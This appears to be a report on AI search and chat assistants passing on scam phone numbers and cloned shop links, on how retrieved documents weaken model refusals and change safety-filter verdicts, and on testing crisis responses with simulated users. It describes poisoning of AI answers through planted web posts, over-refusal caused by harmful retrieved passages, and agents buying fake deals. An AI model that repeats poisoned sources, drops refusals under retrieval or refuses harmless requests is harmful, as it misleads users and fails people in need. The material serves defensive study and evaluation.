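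Something similar happened in New Zealand a year later. The partner of Ruairi O'Shea, a writer for the consumer organization Consumer NZ, received an email warning that malware had infected her Android device. O'Shea (2025) recounts in *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* that he searched for the sender's address. AI Overviews, Google's summaries above its search results, described the address as a legitimate one for Google's security alerts. Google's press office told him that it was not. Google said in general terms that its features sometimes misinterpret web content, so the summary may have misread a page rather than invented the claim.

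An assistant can send people to the wrong contact even when no scammer is involved. In *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems* (2026), Koebler reports that people have been emailing his newsroom for help with technical problems. He blames the large technology companies for offering so little customer service. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026), the newsroom received dozens of messages that seemed to be AI-written, and its staff reviewed a few conversations in which ChatGPT had suggested the outlet. Nobody has estimated how often this happens, but these cases suggest that an assistant may offer a poor contact when no good one is available. Fraudsters can exploit the same lack of good contacts.

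A developer needs to know which of these errors is occurring because they have different remedies. To catch an invented number, the system can check that every number in the answer also appears in a retrieved page, which is a simple text match that takes almost no compute. But a fraudster's number passes this check because it is on the page. To catch deceptive content, the system has to examine where the page came from.

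### Three incidents in AI search

In August 2025, Google's AI Overviews were found to have given users several false support numbers. *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, records that the feature repeatedly displayed fraudulent numbers and that victims reported financial losses and unauthorized charges. The entry does not estimate the number of victims, and its summary is AI-generated, which makes it a weak source for details.

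In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had linked to cloned websites of two British retailers, the shoe and handbag seller Russell & Bromley and the home furnishings chain Dunelm. The clones copied the retailers' designs, offered discounts of up to 80%, and stole buyers' payment details without delivering anything. Shoppers could be sent to these sites without asking for a discount. According to Futurism, ChatGPT recommended them when someone asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags.

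Russell & Bromley had gone into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2026, and the clothing chain Next had absorbed it. It no longer had its own official website, but people still searched for the brand. Finding the cloned pages in an ordinary web search would be enough to explain why ChatGPT linked to them. It is also possible, as Anna Jones of Ask Silver told The Guardian, that someone had "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT with misleading data.

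In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described a larger campaign known as Dark Sourcery. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) reports that the attackers were getting false telephone numbers, email addresses and links into AI answers. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), the fullest account, reports that the researchers built a detection system that found active attacks on 374 brands, mainly airlines such as Lufthansa and Delta, travel platforms and banks. This figure doesn't measure how many answers contained a false number or how many people called one.

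Thousands of new scam posts appeared each day, some of them on government and university websites. When a site removed a post, an assistant could still find the phone number in cached copies elsewhere. People who called reached a professional-sounding call center that offered to help with real tasks, such as changing a flight, but charged far more than the official price. Some victims may have got what they asked for without realizing they had been cheated, in which case complaints would understate the problem.

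### Who is responsible for a false number

The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google said its rewards program for reporting security flaws does not cover misleading AI-generated information. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Some of the impersonated companies said they were not responsible for fixing the problem because nobody had breached their systems.

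These replies are narrower than the denial of liability reported in Globes' headline, because a company can decline to pay a reward for a report without taking a position on who should compensate a victim. The replies do show that the usual process for handling security flaws doesn't suit this kind of failure.

An assistant can make an error in only some of its answers, so OpenAI's objection makes less sense here than it would for a software bug that either occurs or doesn't. If an assistant gives a false number in 5% of its answers to a question, an engineer who asks the question ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing that number (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), although one user in twenty would still get it. The right test is to ask the question many times and report how often the error appears. In an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl, described by ConsumerAffairs (2026), about half of the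 brands that AI tools suggested changed when the researchers repeated a question. But models also recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs, so some false answers are very easy to reproduce.

O'Shea argues that companies should be responsible for what their AI tells people. He cites a British Columbia tribunal's 2024 ruling against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

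That reasoning fits better when a company's AI is wrong about the company itself. Air Canada's chatbot was wrong about the airline's fares, Meta's assistant about Meta's support line, and Google's summary about an email address that supposedly belonged to Google. It fits less well when ChatGPT gives a false number for Lufthansa, because OpenAI is neither the airline nor the writer of the page. A ruling from one provincial tribunal also does not bind courts in other countries.

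Google told O'Shea that the vast majority of AI Overviews are helpful and that people can easily follow the links to learn more. This defense is weak when the overview gives a support number, because someone who has the number has little reason to open the page it came from. O'Shea points out that Google bears none of the loss, which falls on the victim or the victim's bank. Consumer NZ wants a law that requires banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms to act against scams and sets out their liability if they don't.

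### How often assistants repeat a scam

The best-known figures come from Podqi, a company that sells anti-counterfeiting services to brands. In September 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. The Verge reported the results in November. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) gives examples of the questions, such as where to buy a brand, whether it ships internationally and what its regional websites are.

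According to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds, and about 9% of them contained a risky site. The share was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned the user against it. This means about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site.

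ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its risky answers. Perplexity and Gemini together warned users in about 3% of theirs, assuming Podqi collected the same number of answers from each assistant.

Risky addresses were especially common in answers to questions about international delivery and local versions of a site, appearing in 16% of them. Sometimes an assistant invented a regional shop for a brand that had none. In one answer, Perplexity presented an unrelated site as the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for smaller ones, perhaps because well-known brands have more genuine pages to fill the search results.

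Podqi counted abandoned domains as risky, along with shops that impersonated a brand or sold suspected counterfeits. A fraudster can't use an abandoned domain to steal card details without first taking it over. Podqi also wrote the questions itself, and the test didn't measure how many real shoppers followed such a link or lost money. Podqi and Ask Silver both sell or provide protection against scams, so they benefit when the public worries about scams.

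The share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds. The drop may reflect better assistants or different search results, and a few weeks is too short to establish a trend. Google and OpenAI said they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity cited its strong results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate.

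Luo, Peng and colleagues found much higher rates because they started from known malicious sites (*The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, 2025, later retitled *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*). In late 2024, they gathered about 24,000 addresses from three threat databases, narrowed them to 325 live sites they confirmed were harmful, and picked 100 at random. They used a language model to reduce each site to five keywords, then entered those keywords into seven AI search products.

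In one study, 47% of the responses were risky, meaning that a malicious site appeared in the answer or in the list of pages consulted. The answer itself cited a malicious site in 34% of responses. Some of those answers included a warning or identified the genuine site, but 24% did neither, according to the study's published counts. The searches closely matched the malicious sites' own text, and some were about piracy or gambling, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary shopper would encounter a scam.

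ChatGPT's search retrieved a malicious page for 61 of the 100 queries but cited such a page in only 21 answers. Perplexity retrieved malicious pages for 43 queries and cited them in 35 answers. Either the ranking or the model was therefore keeping many malicious pages out of ChatGPT's answers after retrieval.

Luo and colleagues also turned the keywords into natural questions and concluded that the questions were generally safer. More answers were free of malicious sites, but the number that cited one without a warning fell only from 169 to 165 of 700. Improvements in ChatGPT, Perplexity and others offset worse results from Grok and two Chinese products, Doubao and Kimi.

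Entering a malicious address directly was even riskier. The team gave Grok the addresses of malicious sites that it had previously retrieved but left out of its answers. Grok could open 49 of them, and it included 40 of those in its answers without a warning. Someone who pastes in a link to check whether it is safe, much as the man did with the Facebook number, may therefore get only a summary of what the site claims about itself.

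In a study published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues examined who can write the pages that assistants cite. They collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search platforms. The citations were often concentrated on a few sites, and a platform's 20 most-cited sites accounted for 20.5% to 70.8% of its citations. The team also tested 22 publishing platforms among the cited sources and found that 15 made it fairly easy for a new user to open an account and post.

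The team then published posts about a concept it had invented, and eight of the ten AI platforms cited them within seven days. An invented concept is an easy case because no genuine page contradicts the posts, whereas an airline's own website can contradict false posts about it. Liu and colleagues do not claim that anyone can reliably change any answer they choose. But genuine information is similarly lacking when a brand has closed or a company publishes no support number.

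Companies already use such posts for advertising. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a network of accounts that publish promotional articles for paying clients on three Chinese platforms. They asked nine assistants shopping questions that the network had targeted, and found that 4.5% to 20% of the retrievable pages the assistants cited came from the network, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it. Most of the network's clients sold ordinary goods, and the team excluded accounts that mainly advertised fake hotlines, so these figures measure hidden advertising rather than fraud. The study is still relevant to scams because each article looked normal on its own. Tang and colleagues conclude that filters need information about the accounts and platforms behind an article as well as its content.

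### Checks that use more than the text

Luo and colleagues tested two defenses on 70 answers that had cited a malicious site without a warning. The first used a language model instructed to look for risks in each answer, and 64 of the 70 remained high-risk. The second also gave the model a link detector that examined 16 features of a page's address, domain and code, and only 12 remained high-risk.

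The improvement came with many false positives. The stronger defense wrongly flagged 368 of the 1,069 links tested, or 34%. The paper calls this the share of harmless links that were flagged, but the 1,069 include the malicious ones. Among harmless links, the rate was about 55%, excluding Grok, whose published counts do not add up. A defense that discards more than half of the harmless links would make most answers worse, so a developer needs more precise checks or a milder response to each flag.

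A provenance check is more precise when the fact has an official source. For a support number, the system looks up the airline's official domain, opens the contact page and gives the number only if it appears there. The domain must come from a source that fraudsters can't easily change, such as a list that the developer maintains from company registers, because a web search for the official site could return a fraudulent one. In an experiment with two made-up websites, Luo and colleagues found that all eight models they tested on Perplexity took an impostor for the official site and warned users about the genuine one.

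The check requires an extra page visit for each answer and a list that is kept current. It would have caught the Dunelm clones, since Dunelm has an official site to compare them with, but not the Russell & Bromley ones unless the list recorded that the retailer's site had closed. It also has to match the source to the company, because a university's website is an official source for the university's own number, but a post there doesn't verify a number for Lufthansa.

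Site reputation and age are easier to check because they don't require a list of every company's domain. A shop that appeared last week and claims to be a century-old retailer is suspicious. However, these checks miss scam posts on respected websites, which the Dark Sourcery campaign used, and old domains that a fraudster has taken over. They also penalize honest new businesses. Podqi found more risky links for small brands, whose genuine sites probably have the least reputation, so the checks may be least reliable for the brands whose shoppers most need them.

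A warning is easy to add, but users can easily ignore it. The summary that misled O'Shea had a small-print note that AI responses may include mistakes, and Willison argues that no number of disclaimers will prevent such misunderstandings. A specific warning, such as "I couldn't find this number on the airline's website", has a better chance of working because the traveller learns what is wrong and what to do about it, though the fraudster's number is still on the screen.

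Warnings work even less well when an AI agent makes the purchase, because the agent may pay before anyone reads them. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test in which nine models made 6,156 shopping trips. They bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. The choice of model clearly matters when a scam looks suspicious, but every model may miss a well-chosen false number.

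Finally, the assistant can decline to give a number when its sources conflict. This fails if the fraudster has posted the same number in many places and the assistant has not retrieved the genuine one, because the sources then agree. Lasker warns that people trust a number more when several sources appear to confirm it. The assistant can also end up withholding correct numbers, since an airline may have separate ones for each country, for baggage and for bookings. Someone could also post false numbers just to stop assistants from giving the real one.

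An invented example shows how these checks interact. The traveller asks for the support number, and the assistant retrieves five pages:

- the airline's contact page, which gives number A
- a two-week-old site under the airline's name, which gives number B
- a post on a university website, which gives number B
- a thread on a travel forum, which gives number B
- a business directory, which gives number C, an older line that the airline still answers

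Number B is false, but it appears on three of the five pages, and an assistant that trusts the majority would choose it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Site age | Removes the new site, but B still leads with two pages |
| Site reputation | May also remove the forum, but keeps the university post, so A, B and C have one page each |
| No answer when sources conflict | Gives no number |
| Provenance | Gives A, and rejects both B and C |

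The provenance check gives the right answer but rejects C, which also works. If the airline's page offers only a chat service, no number passes, and the assistant should say that it found no official telephone line and link to the contact page instead of choosing the best of the remaining numbers. But if the airline has closed and a fraudster has bought its old domain, an outdated list would lead the assistant to present a false number as verified.

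The right response to a failed check also depends on how much harm a mistake does. As an invented example, suppose an assistant would give a support number in a million answers, and 1% of those numbers are false. A provenance check that rejects 95% of the false numbers and 10% of the genuine ones would stop 9,500 false numbers and let 500 through. It would also reject 99,000 genuine numbers, so more than nine in ten of its rejections would be wrong. Users would soon lose patience if each rejection produced a flat refusal, but if it produced a link to the airline's own contact page, a mistake would usually mean only one extra click. That is far less harmful than a needless police visit or abandoning someone in a crisis, which can result from a self-harm filter's mistakes. A developer can therefore make this check much stricter than a self-harm filter, provided that the link comes from the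 verified list.

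## How retrieved text changes the model and its filters

A fraudster's page harms the traveller by supplying a false fact. But adding even accurate, harmless pages to a model's input may lead it to answer dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse, and adding them to a filter's input may change the filter's verdict.

### Safe models with safe documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested the idea that retrieval should make a model safer. The reasoning is that a model answering from trusted documents invents less and, if the documents contain nothing dangerous, should have little dangerous material to pass on. The study put 5,592 harmful questions to each of eleven models from 2023 and 2024, first without documents and then with five paragraphs that a keyword search had picked from English Wikipedia. When paragraphs were supplied, the prompt restricted the model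 to answering from them, though letting it also use its own knowledge made almost no difference. Llama Guard 2, a moderation classifier, classified the replies.

Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently when given retrieved documents, and unsafe replies rose sharply. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and those replies spread from 7 of 16 categories of harm to all 16.

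Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, so An and colleagues had two models check the retrieved paragraphs. Only 5.3% of the sets of five contained a harmful answer. The table gives the share of unsafe replies for five of the models, depending on what they received:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
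| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents do the most damage each time, but they are rare. About 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe replies came after safe documents.

An and colleagues read a sample of these replies and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it drew on a text about why people deny climate change, and how to answer them, to write a speech denying climate change. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own training, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect, but did not directly test, that safety training, which mostly consists of plain questions, carries over poorly to summarizing sources.

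An and colleagues tested three possible influences on a model's safety when it is given documents. The model's own safety mattered, since the models that were safest without documents were mostly the safest with them. The documents also mattered, and a single one was enough to change a model's behavior. The third influence was the model's skill at using documents. Gemma-7B appeared immune because it lacked this skill. It refused 22% of harmless questions even when given paragraphs that contained the answers.

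The comparison changed the instructions along with the documents. Telling a model to answer from the retrieved text may itself make it more compliant, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the documents.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in systems that decide when to search. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o mini refused 75% without retrieval and 57% with web search. Adding safety reminders raised the refusal rate to 73%. The same reminders did not help a small Mistral model, whose refusal rate had fallen from 86% to 57% and was 55% with the reminders.

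Yu and colleagues also found that one document caused most of the decline, and that retrieving more documents or more accurate ones changed little. They concluded that the effect is largely independent of what the documents contain. But their systems always searched for material on the user's question, so the experiment couldn't show what irrelevant documents would do.

### Which documents do the damage

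Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, supplied the missing comparison. They wrote harmful questions with answers in Wikipedia and, instead of running a search, chose the documents themselves. Each of 346 questions appeared with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents about subjects such as birds and gardens. The table gives the share of replies that conveyed the specific harmful answer:

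| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three moderation classifiers also judged, by majority vote, whether each reply was harmful. Again, every model did worst when the documents contained the answer and best when the documents were random. Extra text alone therefore doesn't make a model unsafe, and the documents' content matters a great deal, contrary to what Yu and colleagues concluded.

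The results only partly support An and colleagues' finding about safe documents. When given documents that were on topic but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave about as many harmful replies as with no documents, or fewer. Phi-4 gave slightly more, and only Qwen gave clearly more. In one example, the model refused a question when it had no documents. When it was given documents on the topic, its reply stated that they lacked the answer and then supplied one from its training.

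The two studies probably got different results because they used different materials. An and colleagues included requests to write harmful content, such as the speech, and a harmless article can help with those. RAG-Safety-Bench contains only factual questions, and its makers checked that the documents on the same topic did not answer them.

In a third experiment, reported in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open models web pages that argued against the harmful act or warned about it. An automated judge scored the replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with an irrelevant page and 2.25 with a page that opposed the act or warned about it, so even warnings made the models more compliant.

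However, four of those eight models belong to the Qwen 2.5 family. Their scores rose by an average of 0.70 points, compared with 0.20 for the other four. Both studies tested three of the same models and found that Qwen 2.5 7B became clearly less safe, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B changed little. Among six commercial models, the increase was under 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, and between 0.2 and 0.7 for DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini models.

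Harmless pages are thus a serious problem for some models and a minor one for others, but pages that contain the dangerous answer affected all five models in RAG-Safety-Bench. These are small open models, because testing commercial ones would have broken their terms of service. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models behind the main consumer products, and more relevant to a company that runs a small model on its own documents. When the documents contained the answer, Ministral and Qwen gave more harmful replies about suicide and self-harm, while the other three stayed relatively safe.

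A developer can also avoid unnecessary searches, such as a web search for a request to write a farewell letter. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that systems that always added documents were usually more harmful than those that let the model answer without searching. Making search optional only partly solves the problem, because the safest model in those tests still gave harmful replies 11.2% of the time when it could search, compared with 1.9% when it could not.

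### Refusals for the wrong reason

In RAG-Safety-Bench, models given random documents replied safely partly because they couldn't find an answer. In one case, Phi-4 was asked about causing deaths and given no documents. It said it could not help with harmful activities and suggested where to find support. When given random documents with the same question, it said only that they did not cover the subject. A moderation classifier would pass both replies, but only the first would direct a person in danger to support.

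Retrieved text can also cause over-refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, asked models harmless questions and mixed harmful passages into the retrieved documents. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Many of the document sets were mostly or entirely harmful, so these rates are far higher than an ordinary search would produce. Still, someone who asks how to support a suicidal friend could get a refusal because one retrieved page describes a suicide in detail.

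Maskey and colleagues reduced Llama's rate to 4.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote. They tuned the adjustment on part of their test set. The reported rates cover only harmless questions, so a developer would need to check that the model still refuses harmful ones.

### Filters that change their verdicts

Many moderation classifiers are themselves language models, so retrieved documents can affect them too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models, which are general-purpose open models from OpenAI that were prompted to act as filters.

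For an input filter, they compared its verdict on a question alone with its verdict on the same question plus five Wikipedia paragraphs. For an output filter, they kept the reply the same and changed only whether the paragraphs appeared beside the question. The paragraphs were meant to be harmless, so the verdict should not change. When it does, She and colleagues call it a flip:

flip rate = number of changed verdicts / number of cases

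Calculating the flip rate doesn't require labeled cases, because it compares the filter with itself. A low flip rate doesn't mean the filter is accurate, though, since a filter that flagged everything would have a flip rate of zero.

Across 6,795 harmful questions, input filters changed their verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Output filters changed their verdicts in 8.4% of cases. Because the replies had no labels, She et al. inspected 150 of the changed verdicts by hand, 30 for each filter, and found that 64% had changed for the worse.

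Suppose an output filter checks 10,000 replies and behaves like this average. Adding the documents changes 840 verdicts, of which about 538 become wrong and 302 become right, so the filter makes 236 more mistakes overall. If it judged 9,000 replies correctly before, it now judges 8,764 correctly. Its accuracy falls only from 90% to 87.6%, even though it now misjudges about 538 replies that it used to judge correctly.

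Retrieved documents can cause filters to raise false alarms as well as miss harm. In a larger sample that included replies to harmless questions, almost half of the changed verdicts went from safe to unsafe. The share of changes that were for the worse ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4, though 30 replies per filter is too few for a precise comparison.

Input filters shifted more consistently in one direction. On 1,569 harmless questions chosen because they sound alarming, the filters changed their verdicts about 14% of the time, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. Wikipedia text apparently pushes an input filter towards "safe", so it raises fewer false alarms on harmless questions but also misses more harmful ones. In effect, retrieval raises the threshold for flagging a question without the developer choosing to raise it.

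A filter may be steady on inputs but unsteady on outputs, or the reverse. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second steadiest of the five as an input filter but the least steady as an output filter, where it changed 15% of its verdicts. Llama Guard 4 changed 24% of its verdicts as an input filter, the most of any filter, but was the steadiest of the Llama Guard models as an output filter.

As with the models, one document was enough to cause much of the instability in the output filters. Irrelevant documents affected most filters slightly less than relevant ones, but they still changed many verdicts. The models in RAG-Safety-Bench, by contrast, gave their safest replies with random documents. A search result that leaves the model's reply safe may therefore still change the filter's verdict.

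Simple fixes helped only a little. Having the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on replies. Telling the filters to ignore the documents reduced flips for all five output filters and three of the input filters. But for four of the five input filters, a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse.

### What to show the filter

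The simplest remedy is to leave the retrieved documents out of the filter's input when checking for harmful content. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell filters to developers, both allow this. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* notes that a retrieval product may need to check only the user's prompt, not the search results. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application*, the developer can run that check before the search begins.

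Microsoft advises developers to mark retrieved documents in the prompt. According to its documentation for the classic version of its Foundry platform, the filter checks the user's latest message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft offers separate checks for marked documents, which look for planted instructions and test whether a reply is grounded in its sources. Checking only the latest message excludes the documents but also misses warning signs in earlier messages, so developers should remove the documents from the filter's input and keep the relevant conversation.

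If that check leaves out the pages, something else has to examine them. Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on web pages alone, and it flagged only 39% of those that directly enabled a harmful act. When each page was paired with an openly harmful question, it flagged 86% of the pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. With the same pages and a neutral question, it flagged 35%. The result depended more on the question than on the page, so adding the question is a poor way to find dangerous pages.

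Developers can also leave retrieved pages unfiltered by accident. Microsoft lets them place filters at four points in an AI agent: the user's input, the agent's request to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. If a developer assigns a separate set of filters to the agent, that set completely replaces the underlying model's set. If the new set has no filter on tool responses, the agent will read web pages that no filter has checked for harmful content.

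An output filter requires the user's question as context, but a harmful question can cause it to flag a safe reply. In another of Nawal and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 classified replies alongside the harmful questions that had prompted them. It removed most harmful replies, but its false positive rate was 21% to 25%. A developer who blocked every flagged reply would also block many good refusals, including some that direct a person to help.

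The reply's sources should go to a separate grounding check, which looks for claims that the documents don't support. The measure used by She et al. counts any change of verdict as a fault, which is reasonable for checking whether a reply contains self-harm instructions. But whether a telephone number is supported depends entirely on the documents, so a grounding check's verdict should change with them.

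But grounding checks can interfere with crisis support. Amazon's version can flag a reply for adding information not in the source. If a user asks about a medicine and mentions wanting to die, a good reply will add a helpline, which the retrieved leaflet may not contain. Unless the developer exempts such additions, the check could block the helpline, the most important part of the reply.

The following arrangement fits this evidence, though none of these studies tested it as a whole:

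| Check | Text it receives | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, before the search | The question and relevant earlier messages | Danger that comes from a page |
| Harmful or deceptive page | One page at a time, with information about its origin | Harmless text that the model puts to harmful use |
| Harmful reply | The reply, the question and relevant earlier messages | False facts |
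| Grounding | The reply and its sources | False facts that appear in the sources |

A developer still has to test each filter in the position where it will run, with the product's own search system and model. The model's writing style affects the filter. In She and colleagues' tests, replies from Gemma-7B caused the fewest flips in two versions of Llama Guard but the most in the smaller gpt-oss model. Replacing the assistant's model can therefore change how well an unchanged filter works.

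To reduce the labeling in such a test, the developer can run the filter twice on the same stored replies, with and without the documents, and have people label only the replies where the verdict flips. The other replies can't affect the comparison, because the filter is either right both times or wrong both times. In the example above, people would label 840 replies instead of 10,000 and still learn whether the filter makes fewer mistakes with or without the documents.

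## Testing refusals and safe completions in production

Testing a filter shows whether it flags the right text, but not whether a person at risk gets a good reply. To find that out, the developer has to test the assistant as a whole, before release and for as long as people use it. The work has eight steps:

1. Define how the assistant should behave.
2. Write a rubric (a scoring guide) with experts.
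3. Build test conversations, some with a single message and some with many turns.
4. Score the replies.
5. Check the scorer against people.
6. Compare the tests with real conversations.
7. Repeat the tests after every change to the model or the product.
8. Turn incidents into new tests.

OpenAI described a similar process in October 2025. Its first two steps, which David Stephen quotes in *Irish Tech News*, are to map the types of potential harm and begin measuring them.

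### From target behavior to rubric

A request for a farewell letter can come from someone who is emigrating or from someone in despair, so tests need to check for at least two behaviors. The assistant should help the emigrant with the letter, and support the person in despair without writing it. If a developer tests only requests from people in despair, an assistant that refuses every farewell letter can get a perfect score.

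*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test that covers only suicide risk. The mental-health company Spring Health built it with clinicians and revised it after 60 days of public comment. The test rates a chatbot on five dimensions: whether it notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, keeps a supportive tone, and respects the limits of what an AI should do. Each dimension gets one of four ratings: best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, highly likely to harm, or not relevant.

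In early versions, a language model acting as judge rated chatbots against the whole rubric at once, and nobody could tell why it had chosen its ratings. The team therefore broke the rubric into a sequence of up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions. Each question checks for one specific fault, starting with the worst. If the judge finds a fault, that fault determines the rating for the dimension, and the judge moves on to the next one. A chatbot earns "best practice" on a dimension only if the judge goes through every question and finds no faults.

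The developer can then see which fault lowered the chatbot's rating. But the judge records only the first fault in each dimension, so the developer may not find a second one until they have fixed the first.

A fixed rubric is less suitable for conversations where nobody is in immediate danger. Someone who asks how to support a depressed partner may not need a crisis line, and a good answer depends on the details. OpenAI argues that most evaluations use criteria that are too broad and set in advance, and its MentalHealthBench uses narrower ones. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, written with clinicians from 22 countries. With about four criteria per conversation, a single disputed one can change a conversation's score considerably.

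### Simulated users

Single-message tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they can't show how an assistant handles a hint that comes in the tenth message. A longer test needs a user who responds to what the assistant writes. Using people in crisis as test subjects would be unethical, and actors are expensive, so most developers use a simulated user, a language model that plays a person with a set profile.

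VERA-MH has 100 profiles for simulated users. Thirty have a high risk of suicide, 30 medium, 30 low, and 10 none. They also differ in age, social isolation, recent events and willingness to talk about suicidal thoughts. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per profile, with up to 30 turns each. Their first simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team told later ones to write in a style that fits the profile and to leave once the chatbot has nothing more to offer. Many now end the conversation in apparent frustration.

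Clinicians still find simulated users only moderately convincing. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 conversations generated with an earlier set of ten profiles. They rated the realism of the users' way of communicating 2.9 out of 5 on average, and some found the users repetitive. Their estimates matched the profile in 72% of ratings for suicide risk, but in only 36.5% for how openly the user disclosed it.

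The second mismatch is more serious because assistants do worst with people who only hint at danger. If a profile calls for hints and the simulated user states the risk outright, the assistant passes an easier test than the developer intended. A developer can reduce this problem by having clinicians label how open each simulated user was, then grouping the results by those labels instead of by profile.

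Simulated users are hard to compare with real ones. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for a benchmark with 200 profiles covering suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and found that the wording of its simulated users overlapped substantially with that of real people. But the 50 real conversations came from studies that had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison covers only simulated users without a risk and does not show that those in danger resemble real people in danger.

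Profiles can also differ by the user's vulnerability. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit method called SIM-VAIL. It combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky, to make 30 types of user. Each type talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations in total, and a judge model scored every turn on 13 kinds of risk.

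The method is based on the idea that a reply can suit one person and harm another. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask again and again whether a surface is contaminated. Each reassuring answer brings brief relief, which makes the person more likely to ask again and sustains the compulsion. A rubric that rewards reassurance would score this conversation highly.

On average, concerning behavior was most common with users who had psychosis or mania and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder usually received safe replies, but not when they wanted emotional dependence or help with a risky plan. Risk grew as conversations went on, and it grew faster for users with mania or psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found trade-offs, which suggest that reducing one kind of harm may increase another. Results therefore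 need to be reported separately for each type of user and each type of harm.

These figures don't estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because the simulated users deliberately pushed the chatbots towards failure. Conversations lasted at most ten turns and ended early if the simulated user achieved its aim, so the worst ones may be missing from the later turns. If so, the study understates how quickly risk grows. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, apart from Grok, but all nine have since been superseded. One of the two corresponding authors works at Microsoft AI, and Microsoft's Copilot was not tested.

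### Checking the judge against clinicians

Tens of thousands of conversations are too many for people to read, so a language model usually scores them. Before relying on its scores, the developer needs to know how often clinicians would agree with them and how often clinicians agree with one another.

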